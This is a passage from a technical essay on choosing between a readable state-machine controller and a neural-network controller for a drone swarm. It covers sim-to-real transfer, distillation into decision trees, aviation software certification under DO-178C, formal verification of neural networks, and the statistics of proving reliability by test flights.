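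*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained over a wide range of variation may settle on cautious actions that work tolerably for every version of the robot but less well for any particular one. Where precision matters, it recommends measuring the important dynamics accurately and randomising only what remains uncertain. Randomisation can thus lose part of the performance advantage it is meant to preserve. The theory is also incomplete. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) notes that the known mathematical bounds on the performance lost between simulation and reality all assume, at a minimum, a finite set of actions, whereas robot commands usually vary continuously.

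More recent work with real robots is encouraging but uneven. In *ESP* (2023), researchers trained e-pucks in simulation to swap positions in a formation, then transferred the policies directly to real robots. With plain multi-agent training, two robots were within five centimetres of each other in 5.8% of recorded states. Training that also exploited the symmetry of the task cut this to 2.2%. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) reports that policies trained to imitate demonstrations produced recognisable behaviour on real TurtleBots in nearly every case. However, one policy that should have spread the robots out gathered them instead. Scores also changed unevenly between simulation and reality, and one mission went better in reality. *JaxRobotarium* (2025), a platform for training multi-robot policies, still showed gaps between simulation and reality on most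 tasks. In its predator and prey task, slightly different positions could change how the prey behaved, and the runs then diverged dramatically.

Zhang and colleagues achieved the most impressive transfer. Their policy ran on six real quadrupeds without further training. With no communication between them, the robots crossed a narrow bridge from both ends, took turns at a gap one robot wide, and found their way through trees and a cluttered room. They consistently yielded to the right, though nobody had programmed them to. The paper mainly describes what the robots did in these real runs, and its success rates come from simulation.

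The 2021 result is therefore dated as a judgment of neural networks in general. It tested evolved networks, the simplest of which had only 50 weights, and training has improved a great deal since. It still holds as a warning about scores from simulation. None of the newer experiments compared a modern policy with an automatically designed state machine on the same real robots.

### What a readable copy of a network loses

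Another way to measure how much inspectability reduces effectiveness is to copy a good network's behaviour into a readable form, usually a decision tree, and see how much worse the copy performs. Engineers call the copying distillation and the original network the teacher.

The best-known method is VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It works in rounds, which are also described in *MAVIPER* (2022), an extension to several agents.

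1. Engineers train the teacher by reinforcement learning. They keep its value estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s.
2. They run the teacher and record the situations that arise. In later rounds they run the latest tree instead.
3. They look up what the teacher would do in each recorded situation and add these pairs to the data from earlier rounds.
4. They draw a new sample from all the data. The weight of each situation is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the reward to expect from following the teacher and the minimum is over all possible actions.
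5. They fit a decision tree to the sample with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one question at a time.
6. They repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, and keep the tree that does best in a final check.

Running the tree in step 2 matters because its small mistakes lead to situations that the teacher never got into. A tree trained only on the teacher's own runs would have no examples of how to recover.

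The weights in step 4 direct the tree's limited questions to situations where a wrong action loses a lot of value. If a drone is in open air and its possible actions are worth 10, 9.8 and 9.7, the weight is 0.3. If another drone is six metres ahead, so that swerving is worth 10 and flying straight on is worth −50, the weight is 60, and this situation is 200 times as likely as the first to enter the sample. The 2018 paper also proves that the total score the tree gives up exactly equals its average loss per step, measured over the tree's own runs, times the number of steps. The loss at each step is the value of following the teacher minus the value of the tree's action.

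*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses a related method to distill ten networks into trees with a maximum size of 1,024. The tasks are standard simulated tests, and the table gives average rewards for six of them.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander with continuous thrust | 262 | 236 |
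| HalfCheetah (run on two legs) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (walk on two legs) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On the small tasks, the trees lost little or nothing. On LunarLander, the tree beat its teacher network, so the teacher cannot have been close to the best possible policy. On the two running tasks, which need continuous commands to six motors, the trees lost 44% and 54% of the score. This fits the arithmetic about cutting inputs into steps, because each leaf of an ordinary tree holds one fixed command and smooth running needs commands that change all the time.

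These losses probably overestimate what a readable controller must give up. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than those of earlier methods, do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. The best tree of a given size might do better than any tree made by copying. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) also notes that copying favours students that resemble the teacher, which complicates using small networks as a comparison.

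The trees in these studies are also often too big to read, so trees small enough to read could lose more effectiveness than the studies report. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled policies into decision trees for five to seven simulated drones that moved on a grid and exchanged messages. A tree agreed with its network on 97.9% of decisions when it used fifty hand-designed measurements, such as the distance to the nearest target, but on 78.2% when it used only the raw sensor readings.

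Even with 97.9% agreement, a drone controlled by a tree that makes 200 decisions in a run would differ from the original network about four times if disagreements were independent, and only about one run in seventy would contain no difference. Whether a difference matters depends on when it happens, which VIPER's weights take into account. In this case, the researchers found that the original networks' safety figures were within 0.6 percentage points of those calculated from the trees.

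Each tree had roughly 1,800 leaves, which would take five hours to read at ten seconds a leaf. As with the million-leaf tree, software can check these trees, which was the researchers' aim, but a person can't usefully inspect them. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) points out that a reader has to trace even a tree with five splits path by path, and argues that a compact formula is easier to understand.

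### Building a readable swarm from the start

Designers can also use the network during design without running it on the robots. Coppola, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A model-based framework for learning transparent swarm behaviors*, began with 500 simulations in which the robots followed random policies. They used these to train a network to predict the swarm's overall score from the proportion of robots in each local state. A local state is what one robot can sense, such as having three neighbours. An optimiser then used the network to find the desired local states, which are those associated with a high score.

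The researchers used the same 500 runs to estimate how often each action takes a robot from one local state to another, and how often other robots' movements change its state when it takes no action. They then used PageRank, Google's measure for ranking web pages, to search for the policy that makes the desired states most likely. The robots carry only the resulting table of probabilities. In the simplest gathering task, the table has eight entries, one for each possible number of neighbours, and each entry is the probability that the robot moves.

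The researchers compared these tables with policies from ordinary evolution on three gathering tasks and one foraging task. The tables matched the evolved policies on three of the four tasks and fell short on one gathering task, where the robots settled too greedily and explored too little. Evolution needed 500 simulations per generation for 100 to about 300 generations, so the new method did nearly as well with at most a hundredth of the simulations. The researchers also used the record of state changes to look for dead ends. They found a real one in the foraging task, where no robot at the nest will go out again if all of them have just sensed the largest measurable fall in food.

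Two things limit what these results show about how much effectiveness is lost by using inspectable controllers. The evolved policies were apparently tables of the same kind, so the comparison measures how efficiently the method designs readable controllers, not how they compare with networks. All the trials were also in simulation with 8 to 30 local states, whereas controller B takes 24 continuous numbers. The robots had no command for standing still, so one gathering policy learned to stop by balancing its forward drive against the push of its collision avoidance. Real robots might not hold that balance. Even a readable table can depend on a detail of the simulator, though a designer has a better chance of noticing it.

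### Whether the advantage matters in a fight

A modest advantage per drone can decide a contest between equal numbers, but it can also be cheap to offset with more drones. In Frederick Lanchester's model of aimed fire, from the First World War, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units and their effectiveness. A force's strength then equals its effectiveness per unit times the square of its numbers. If drones running controller B were 20% more effective than drones running controller A, a force using A would need √1.2 times as many drones to match them, or 33 against 30. If they were twice as effective, it would need 43. At $3,500 each, the price the Pentagon's drone programme fixed for a close-quarters drone, the extra drones would cost about $10,500 in the first case and $45,500 in the second.

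The model assumes that every drone can engage every enemy, and that the force has the launchers, batteries and airspace for the extra drones. Crowding also counts against adding drones, because 43 drones form 903 pairs that must stay apart, compared with 435 for 30. Where one drone has to win alone, as in a dogfight, numbers may not help. For cheap swarms, though, a lower score per drone doesn't imply that a less capable controller loses battles.

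An enemy also adapts, so the worst case matters more than the average. In Controller A, the Avoid rule takes priority over everything else, so an enemy who knew this could fly a few decoys close to the searchers and keep them away from a vehicle. A designer who reads the rules can foresee this weakness and change them.

Networks have weaknesses of this kind that are harder to see. Researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, and it won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into positions it misjudged. KataGo's average strength against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness.

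Few experiments with real swarms include an opponent. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) describes one with ten e-pucks in an arena two metres square, in which both the defenders and the adversaries ran policies from simulation. Training for robustness raised the average reward by 14% over the best alternative. One older learning method that had coped in simulation failed completely on the robots, as several malfunctioned and the group did not gather. All the controllers compared were learned, so the experiment shows that training methods differ under attack but does not test rule-based controllers.

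### How the premises stand

The expressiveness premise is true, and it matters most when a controller reads raw images or has to issue many smooth commands at once. The results with distilled trees suggest that the difference can disappear when there are few inputs.

Training often finds better policies than the rules researchers write as baselines. There is much less evidence that it beats rules that a search has tuned for the same score, and the maze shows that extra freedom can make the result worse.

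In the best controlled evidence on swarms, neural networks transferred worse from simulation to real robots than inspectable controllers did. Newer methods have probably narrowed the gap, especially when the network sets velocities and conventional software controls the motors, but an advantage in simulation may not carry over to real robots.

The adversary premise is the least tested of the four. An advantage per drone matters in war, but how much depends on the price of extra drones and on how each controller fails when an enemy tries to make it fail.

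In the invented mission, camera software detects the vehicles for both controllers, which handle only spacing and search patterns. The evidence gives no strong reason to expect B to find many more vehicles than a well-tuned version of A. A fair test would use an automated search to tune A's thresholds on the same score that B trained on, then fly both controllers on real drones against an opponent who had studied them.

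## The argument that opaque controllers cannot be certified

Suppose the neural network, controller B, found more vehicles than the tuned state machine, controller A, in such a test on real drones. Supporters of A would still object that no authority could properly certify B. They take their standards from civil aviation, which has long-established rules for software that can kill people. Their argument has four premises.

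1. Tracing: certification requires developers to trace every piece of software to a requirement.
2. Coverage: certification also requires tests that exercise the software's whole structure.
3. Mismatch: a trained network supports neither tracing nor meaningful coverage.
4. No substitute: no other evidence can take their place.

### How aviation software gains approval

DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues the same standard as ED-12C. An authority certifies an aircraft and accepts the software as part of it. Engineers first work out what would happen if a function failed. The worst effect determines the software's level, which determines how much evidence the developer must produce.

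| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of an airliner | Every statement, every decision, and every condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major, such as a large increase in the crew's workload | Every statement |
| D | Minor | None |

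Controller A's Avoid rule illustrates tracing and coverage. This version adds an exemption for a drone that is about to touch down.

```
next = current
if distance < 15 and height > 2:
    next = Avoid
```

Tracing starts from a requirement on the whole system, that no two drones come within five metres of each other. From this the engineers derive a software requirement: a drone more than two metres up that detects another within 15 metres shall switch to Avoid, and otherwise the rule shall leave its state unchanged. The three lines implement that requirement. Reviewers trace from the requirement to the code to confirm that nothing is missing, and from the code back to the requirement to confirm that every line has a reason to be there.

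Coverage measures how much of the code the tests run. A test with another drone 12 metres away and a height of 50 metres runs all three lines, which is enough for level C. Level B also needs a test in which the "if" is false, such as a distance of 40 metres at the same height. Level A needs evidence that each condition can change the result by itself, which requires a third test at a distance of 12 metres and a height of one metre.

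Coverage is mainly a way of finding behaviour that nobody asked for, because developers write the tests from the requirements and only then measure the coverage. Suppose a programmer had added "and id is not 7" to the second line while debugging, and forgotten to remove it. Every test that used drone 3 would still pass. But at level A the team would have to show that the extra condition can change the result, and no requirement calls for such a test. They would find the leftover condition before drone 7 flew without collision avoidance.

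The tracing and coverage premises are roughly right for levels A to C. At level D the developer has to trace and test only the high-level requirements and needs no structural coverage, so the argument is weak there.

### Why a network defeats both checks

Controller B's code is short. Assuming its hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common type, a loop multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. Processing one set of sensor readings runs every line. Among 128 hidden units, some sums will almost certainly be negative and others positive, so both outcomes of the only "if" occur as well. A single test would therefore give B full coverage, even by the standard of level A, and would do the same for a network with random weights.

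A stricter measure would treat each hidden unit as a separate branch and require tests that turn each one on and off. A modest number of tests would probably do that, but they would not test all the combinations. B has up to 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) on/off patterns of its hidden units. Many can never occur, but no test programme could cover the rest.

Tracing fails for a related reason. In an August 2025 briefing on their planned standard for machine learning, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE contrasted conventional software, which people design for other people to read, with a learned model, whose low-level design "is not directly traceable to functional needs". SAE International's gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, set out to explain how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI. *Finding Common Ground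 For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes a change from functions that engineers code from requirements to functions that they infer from data.

Controller A has a milder form of the same problem if a search algorithm designed it. A threshold of 80 metres for leaving Spread might be there only because it scored well in simulation. Under DO-178C this would be a derived requirement, one that doesn't follow from a higher requirement. The developer writes it down, gives a reason for it and passes it to the safety engineers. This works for a six-state machine because a person can judge each threshold. Declaring all 5,955 of B's weights to be derived requirements would make the code traceable to them, which would satisfy the wording of the rule but defeat its purpose, because no reviewer could tell whether a weight of 0.37 was right.

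The mismatch premise therefore holds. The "no substitute" premise is weaker, because aviation already accepts mathematical proof in place of some tests under DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. DO-333 also replaces structural coverage with other checks, including one that the set of requirements is complete.

### Proving a property of a network

To prove something about a network, an engineer first states a property as bounds on the inputs that must imply bounds on the output. Suppose a very small network sets a drone's forward speed from the gap g to the drone ahead, in metres, and the drone's present speed v, in metres per second. It has two hidden units:

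h₁ = max(0, g − v − 3)

h₂ = max(0, g − v − 8)

commanded speed y = h₁ − h₂

The property to prove is that y is at most 5 whenever g is between 5 and 15 and v is between 0 and 10. Tests can only sample this region, because it contains infinitely many combinations of gap and speed. A verifier checks the whole region at once, usually in three steps.

1. Interval bounds. The quantity g − v, which can be called s, lies between −5 and 15. So h₁ lies between 0 and 12, and h₂ between 0 and 7. The output can be no more than 12 − 0 = 12. That is true but too loose to prove the property, because h₁ reaches 12 only when s is 15, and then h₂ is 7.
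2. Linear bounds. The verifier now keeps track of how both units depend on s. Over this range h₁ is never above the straight line 0.6(s + 5), and h₂ is never below the line 0.6(s − 8). Subtracting one from the other cancels s and leaves 7.8. The bound is tighter, but still above 5.
3. Branching. The verifier splits the problem according to whether the second unit is off or on. If it is off, s is at most 8, so h₁ is at most 5 and y is at most 5. If it is on, h₁ is s − 3 and h₂ is s − 8, so y is exactly 5. The property holds in both branches, and that completes the proof.

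The property would be false if training had left a weight of 0.9 on the second unit, so that y = h₁ − 0.9h₂. When that unit is on, y would be 0.1s + 4.2, which reaches 5.7 when s is 15. The verifier would report the input that causes this, a drone at rest with a gap of 15 metres, and anyone could confirm the fault by running the network on it.

Some verifiers hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. This is possible because a ReLU unit is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of straight pieces. If z is the sum entering a unit and always lies between l (negative) and u (positive), then h = max(0, z) is equivalent to four inequalities and a switch a, which is either 0 or 1:

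h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u × a, h ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

For the first unit above, l is −8 and u is 12. The engineer adds the opposite of the property, y > 5, and asks the solver for values that satisfy all the constraints. If none exist, the property is proven. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In practice many units stay on, or stay off, throughout the region, so the verifier has to split only the others.

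### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is too large for many aircraft computers. So researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Each network takes five inputs that describe the two aircraft, such as their speeds and the distance between them, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

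In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that extended a classic method for solving linear inequalities to handle ReLU units. They used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. They also proved that verifying such properties is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

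Verifiers have since improved a great deal. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on standard problems. The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each. PyRAT, one of the three, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 42. The tools proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, so the networks failed a quarter of the checks.

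The table gives the best result by any single tool on seven sets of problems. A tool settles a problem if it proves the property or finds a valid counterexample.

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simplified quadcopter | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
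| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The objection that swarm controllers are small enough to verify is well supported. Controller B has 5,955 weights and 24 inputs, and the simplest evolved networks in the Brussels experiments had only 50 weights. The sentence classifier is the closest match to B, with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units, although its hidden units are in one layer and B's are in two. Two tools settled all 1,080 of the classifier's problems with a limit of 20 seconds per problem.

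However, the size of the input region matters as much as the size of the network. Each of the classifier's problems covered a small region around variations of one sentence. A useful property of B would be that it never commands a velocity towards a neighbour less than eight metres away, wherever the other three neighbours are and whatever the camera reports. Verifying this means covering nearly the full range of most of the 24 inputs. Halving every input range once produces 32 smaller regions for ACAS Xu and nearly 17 million for B. Splitting on hidden units avoids some of these regions, but nobody can tell in advance how many splits a given property will need.

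Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the overall winner, α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. An authority would want a reason to trust any of these programs. To provide one, a verifier could write out its proof in a form that a simpler program can check, which the organisers hope to require eventually. Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while a drone's computer rounds after every step.

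Designers can train networks to be easier to verify, and one of the competition's problem sets came from image classifiers trained this way. The most accurate type labelled 85% of test images correctly, but a verifier could prove for only 60% that tiny changes to the pixels would not alter the label. For networks trained to withstand larger changes, the figures were about 57% and 35%. These percentages do not carry over to drone controllers, but they suggest that a designer who wants a verifiable network may have to give up some performance, as a designer who wants readable rules sometimes does.

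### Many networks in one airspace

All the properties above concern a single calculation by a network, but the swarm's separation requirement covers a whole flight. To prove it, a verifier has to combine the network with a model of how a drone moves, calculate every velocity that the network could command from a set of positions, then every position that could result, and repeat the process from those positions. The bounds on the possible positions and velocities usually get looser at each step. In the competition, the quadcopter's designers trained another small network to imitate the aircraft's motion and used it as the flight model, so the proof applies to the imitation rather than to the aircraft's actual motion.

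Several drones make this harder, because the region each one must avoid moves under the control of another network. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) handles any number of drones by checking them pair by pair, and demonstrates the method on up to ten. The thirty drones in the invented mission form many more pairs, but one proof might cover every pair if all the drones run the same controller under the same conditions. With B, however, each drone reacts to its four nearest neighbours, so a proof about two drones would have to hold wherever the others were, including when they leave one drone no safe direction to move.

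Current methods still restrict which neural controllers can be verified. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) found that earlier methods for networks in a control loop each had at least two of four limits: they handled only a single agent, covered only a fixed length of time, ignored uncertainty in the surroundings, or excluded networks with memory. Its method addresses all four, but only for systems that a finite set of piecewise-linear constraints can describe, so real flight has to be approximated. The survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) describes the main trade-off as between formal guarantees and the ability to handle problems of practical size.

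Farooq and Iqbal verified decision-tree copies of the networks, and 16 of the 18 properties they checked held. They calculated a 0.3% probability of collision, below the 1% limit they had set. For comparison, the customary limit for a catastrophic failure on a large airliner is about one in a billion per flight hour. The proof also covers only the trees, and the evidence that the networks behave the same way came from running them.

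Structural coverage helps reviewers find behaviour that nobody asked for, but proofs, even if they all succeed, cover only the properties on the list. Ten proven properties of ACAS Xu do not describe all its advice, though engineers can also compare its networks with the original table, which gives the right answer for each situation it covers. Controller B learned by trial and error, so it has no such table, and nobody can show that its list of requirements is complete.

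### Where the civil rules stand

Regulators are working on another kind of evidence, about the data and the training process. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts that learned behaviour may be hard to describe by breaking requirements down into smaller ones. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. The agency therefore wants evidence that the data represent the system's operating conditions, that the model performs well on cases it did not train on, and that small disturbances do not upset it. EASA (2024) also funded a research project on methods for producing such evidence. This approach adds a data and training stage to the usual sequence of design and testing. EASA also insists that AI must not lower the level of safety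 expected in aviation.

None of this is yet a finished route to approval. EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications in November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels. Reinforcement learning is to be covered later. In June 2026 the agency released a draft of its wider guidance that addresses reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, and it took comments until 12 August.

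The SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard on developing and certifying AI for aerial vehicles and ground equipment. A joint committee has worked on it since 2019, and the first SAE ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives the end of 2026 as the target.

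The draft that the committee presented in 2025 would not help controller B. It covers only models that learn from examples before deployment and do not change afterwards, and only up to level C. Reinforcement learning is left to a second issue, and the working group's analysis of what that would require is due in June 2027. B's designers might try to avoid this restriction by training a new network on examples of B's decisions, which would technically be supervised learning, as it was for ACAS Xu. An authority could then ask why B's decisions are the right examples to learn from. The new network would also still be subject to the limit on levels, and the function that keeps drones apart would probably rank above level C over a crowd, where a collision could kill someone.

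### Neural image recognition in front of readable rules

The camera software that tells controller A when to switch from Sweep to Inspect is also opaque, and nobody can tell from A's rules which shadows, tractors or school buses will trigger the switch. If the argument from tracing and coverage rules out B, it also rules out this software, and with it nearly every swarm that searches autonomously.

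Verification helps less here than with B, because nobody can specify in pixels what a vehicle looks like. Researchers verify something narrower, such as whether small changes to a particular image leave its label unchanged. The 99 settled problems in indoor object recognition concerned a camera that moved by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by tiny fractions of a degree. On a set of networks that recognise traffic signs, the tools proved none of the 45 properties, and the best tool found counterexamples to 36.

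The taxiing controller in the competition steers an aircraft by camera. Its designers put a second network in front of it that generates images of the taxiway from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two that stand for changes in the surroundings. The verification tools then had four inputs to handle instead of thousands, and nine tools settled all 60 problems. But the result holds only for images that the generator can produce, and a real taxiway may have a puddle or a parked lorry that it never generates.

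A still has an advantage because its structure limits what a wrong camera report can do. Avoid and Turn back depend on measured positions and take priority over everything the camera triggers. If the camera mistakes a shed for a lorry, one drone circles it for 20 seconds. In B, the three camera numbers feed into the same calculation as the positions of other drones, so an odd report could in theory affect spacing, though a verifier might be able to prove that it doesn't.

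The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard would suit A's arrangement fairly well. It lets developers treat a learned model and its data processing as a single unit with a defined boundary, while the surrounding software follows the ordinary standards. Camera networks usually learn from labelled images, and the draft covers that type of training. The limit of level C might not matter for a search mission, where a false report wastes a few seconds. If the same report triggered the release of a weapon, a mistake could kill people, so the function would probably rank above level C.

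### What "cannot" means

The argument fails as a claim of principle. The two-unit network above has a proven speed limit, and the ACAS Xu networks have 139 proven properties, although nobody traced any weight to a requirement. Instead of proof, developers can also collect statistics from many test flights, or add a simple monitor that overrides the network when a drone nears a safety limit. No method can prove that a controller meets a requirement that nobody can state precisely, such as "circle only vehicles", and that applies to A as much as to B.

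Whether present methods can prove a claim about B depends on the claim. They can probably prove limits on what a network of B's size commands at one moment, at least over modest regions of input. Proving that thirty drones running B will never come within five metres of each other in real wind is well beyond the published demonstrations. Even a long list of proofs would not rule out strange behaviour that the proved properties do not cover.

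Under present civil rules, the argument is nearly correct for B in any role where a failure could seriously hurt someone. The existing standard requires tracing and coverage that B can't provide in any useful sense, and the planned standard leaves out both B's training method and the most dangerous functions. The second issue of the planned standard may change this. Armed forces approve weapons under their own rules, so the civil rules don't determine what they may do.

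## What testing from the outside can show

Authorities approve pilots and working dogs by watching how well they perform, because nobody can directly observe how they make decisions. Supporters of controller B, the neural network, can argue that a long record of safe flights should qualify it in the same way.

### Pilots, dogs and dolphins

*Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland thesis, contrasts naval approval of aircraft with that of pilots. Officials clear an aircraft through an engineering process for reducing risk, while a commanding officer qualifies a pilot largely on trust, including trust in the pilot's decisions when something abnormal happens.

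The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about dogs in Florida v. Harris (2013). The case concerned Aldo, a German shepherd whose alert at a truck's door handle led an officer to search the truck. Aldo had completed a 120-hour course in detecting drugs and trained for four hours a week, with his handler hiding drugs in some places and leaving others empty. The court's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, held that good results in such a programme can be reason enough to trust an alert. The court also preferred controlled tests to field records, because usually nobody finds out when a dog on patrol misses drugs, whereas the people who set up a test know where the drugs are. This favours controlled trials for drones too, because nobody learns how many vehicles a swarm overlooked on a real search.

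*Analogies in War* (2016), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, applies the argument to weapons. The US Navy uses dolphins and sea lions to hunt for mines. The animals work out of their handlers' sight and adapt to what they find, and the handlers rely on them because they have been trained and certified. The post concludes that autonomous weapons are closer to dolphins than to landmines.

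These comparisons support approval by performance, but the stakes in them are lower. A police search requires only a "fair probability" of finding evidence, and a mistaken alert leads to a needless search. The court also allowed defendants to challenge an alert if the tests were lax or the dog was working in unfamiliar conditions. Crootof (2018) goes further in *Limits of Analogy*, arguing that legal rules made for other entities can't simply be applied to autonomous weapons. The analogies also don't settle how much good performance is enough, which is partly a matter of arithmetic.

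### Counting clean flights

Treat each flight of the whole swarm as one trial, which fails if any drone leaves the box. Suppose that every flight has the same chance p of failing and that the flights are independent. The chance of n clean flights in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen n clean flights can reject a value of p, with confidence C, if it would have produced such a record with a probability of no more than 1 − C. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

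n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n is roughly 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean flights for 95% confidence | Clean flights for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 flights. At twenty minutes each, that is a thousand hours in the air, or five months at twenty flights a day. A test that allows for one failure needs 4,742 flights to support the same claim.

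The formula also shows why a driving test is a poor model for testing a network. One clean run rules out only failure rates above 95%, so an examiner who passes a learner after one drive must rely on other evidence. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) lists some of it, including the applicant's age, an accredited course and any previous licence history. Examiners also rely on common-sense expectations about how people behave, which may not hold for a network. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. That may be true of public trust, but assurance requires the trust to be justified.

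The larger the swarm, the greater the chance that at least one drone has a fault. Suppose each drone has a 0.0001 chance per flight of a fault that makes it leave the box. One drone flying alone would average 10,000 flights between faults. If faults are independent, the chance that at least one drone in a swarm of 100 has the fault is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or just under 0.01, which is about once in 100 flights. With the thirty drones of the invented mission, it is about once in 334.

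### Where testing runs out

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this reasoning to aircraft software at NASA. They considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

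They then examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how quickly the failure rate falls and extrapolate. In one program the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. On that trend, reaching the aviation target would require removing 23 bugs, and the last would take some 340,000 years to appear. The second shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Confirming that joint failures are rare enough takes as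 long as testing the whole system.

These limits don't depend on the software being a neural network, so they also apply to flight tests of controller A, the state machine. They concern extreme reliability, however. A violation rate of 0.001 per twenty-minute flight is about 0.003 per hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as low reliability and which testers can measure. Showing a rate of one in ten million hours, where their highest class begins, would take 30 million hours without a violation at 95% confidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's defence laboratory, takes the more hopeful view that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in every case.

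Armed forces may not need to meet civil aviation's reliability targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. Sophisticated technology protects a crew from the enemy, but simple, conservative designs are better for protecting it from the system's own faults.

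Their paper also gives a rule of thumb for testers who know nothing else about a program. If it has run for t hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another t. Testers who conclude after 1,000 hours that a program will probably last a million must essentially have believed it already. That belief has to come from evidence other than test hours, such as a simple design or small changes to a trusted one. The Pentagon already relies on other evidence for explosives and other energetic materials. According to Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, it fields systems containing them after analyses put the chance of a catastrophic failure below a threshold of one in a million or less, which nobody could confirm by testing.

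### What breaks the inference

The formula assumes that future flights resemble the test flights. Suppose the testers flew 3,000 clean flights in light wind, and one real mission in twenty meets strong wind. Their tests don't measure how B behaves in strong wind. If B leaves the box on one windy flight in ten, its overall rate could be as high as 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.006, six times the rate the testers thought they had ruled out.

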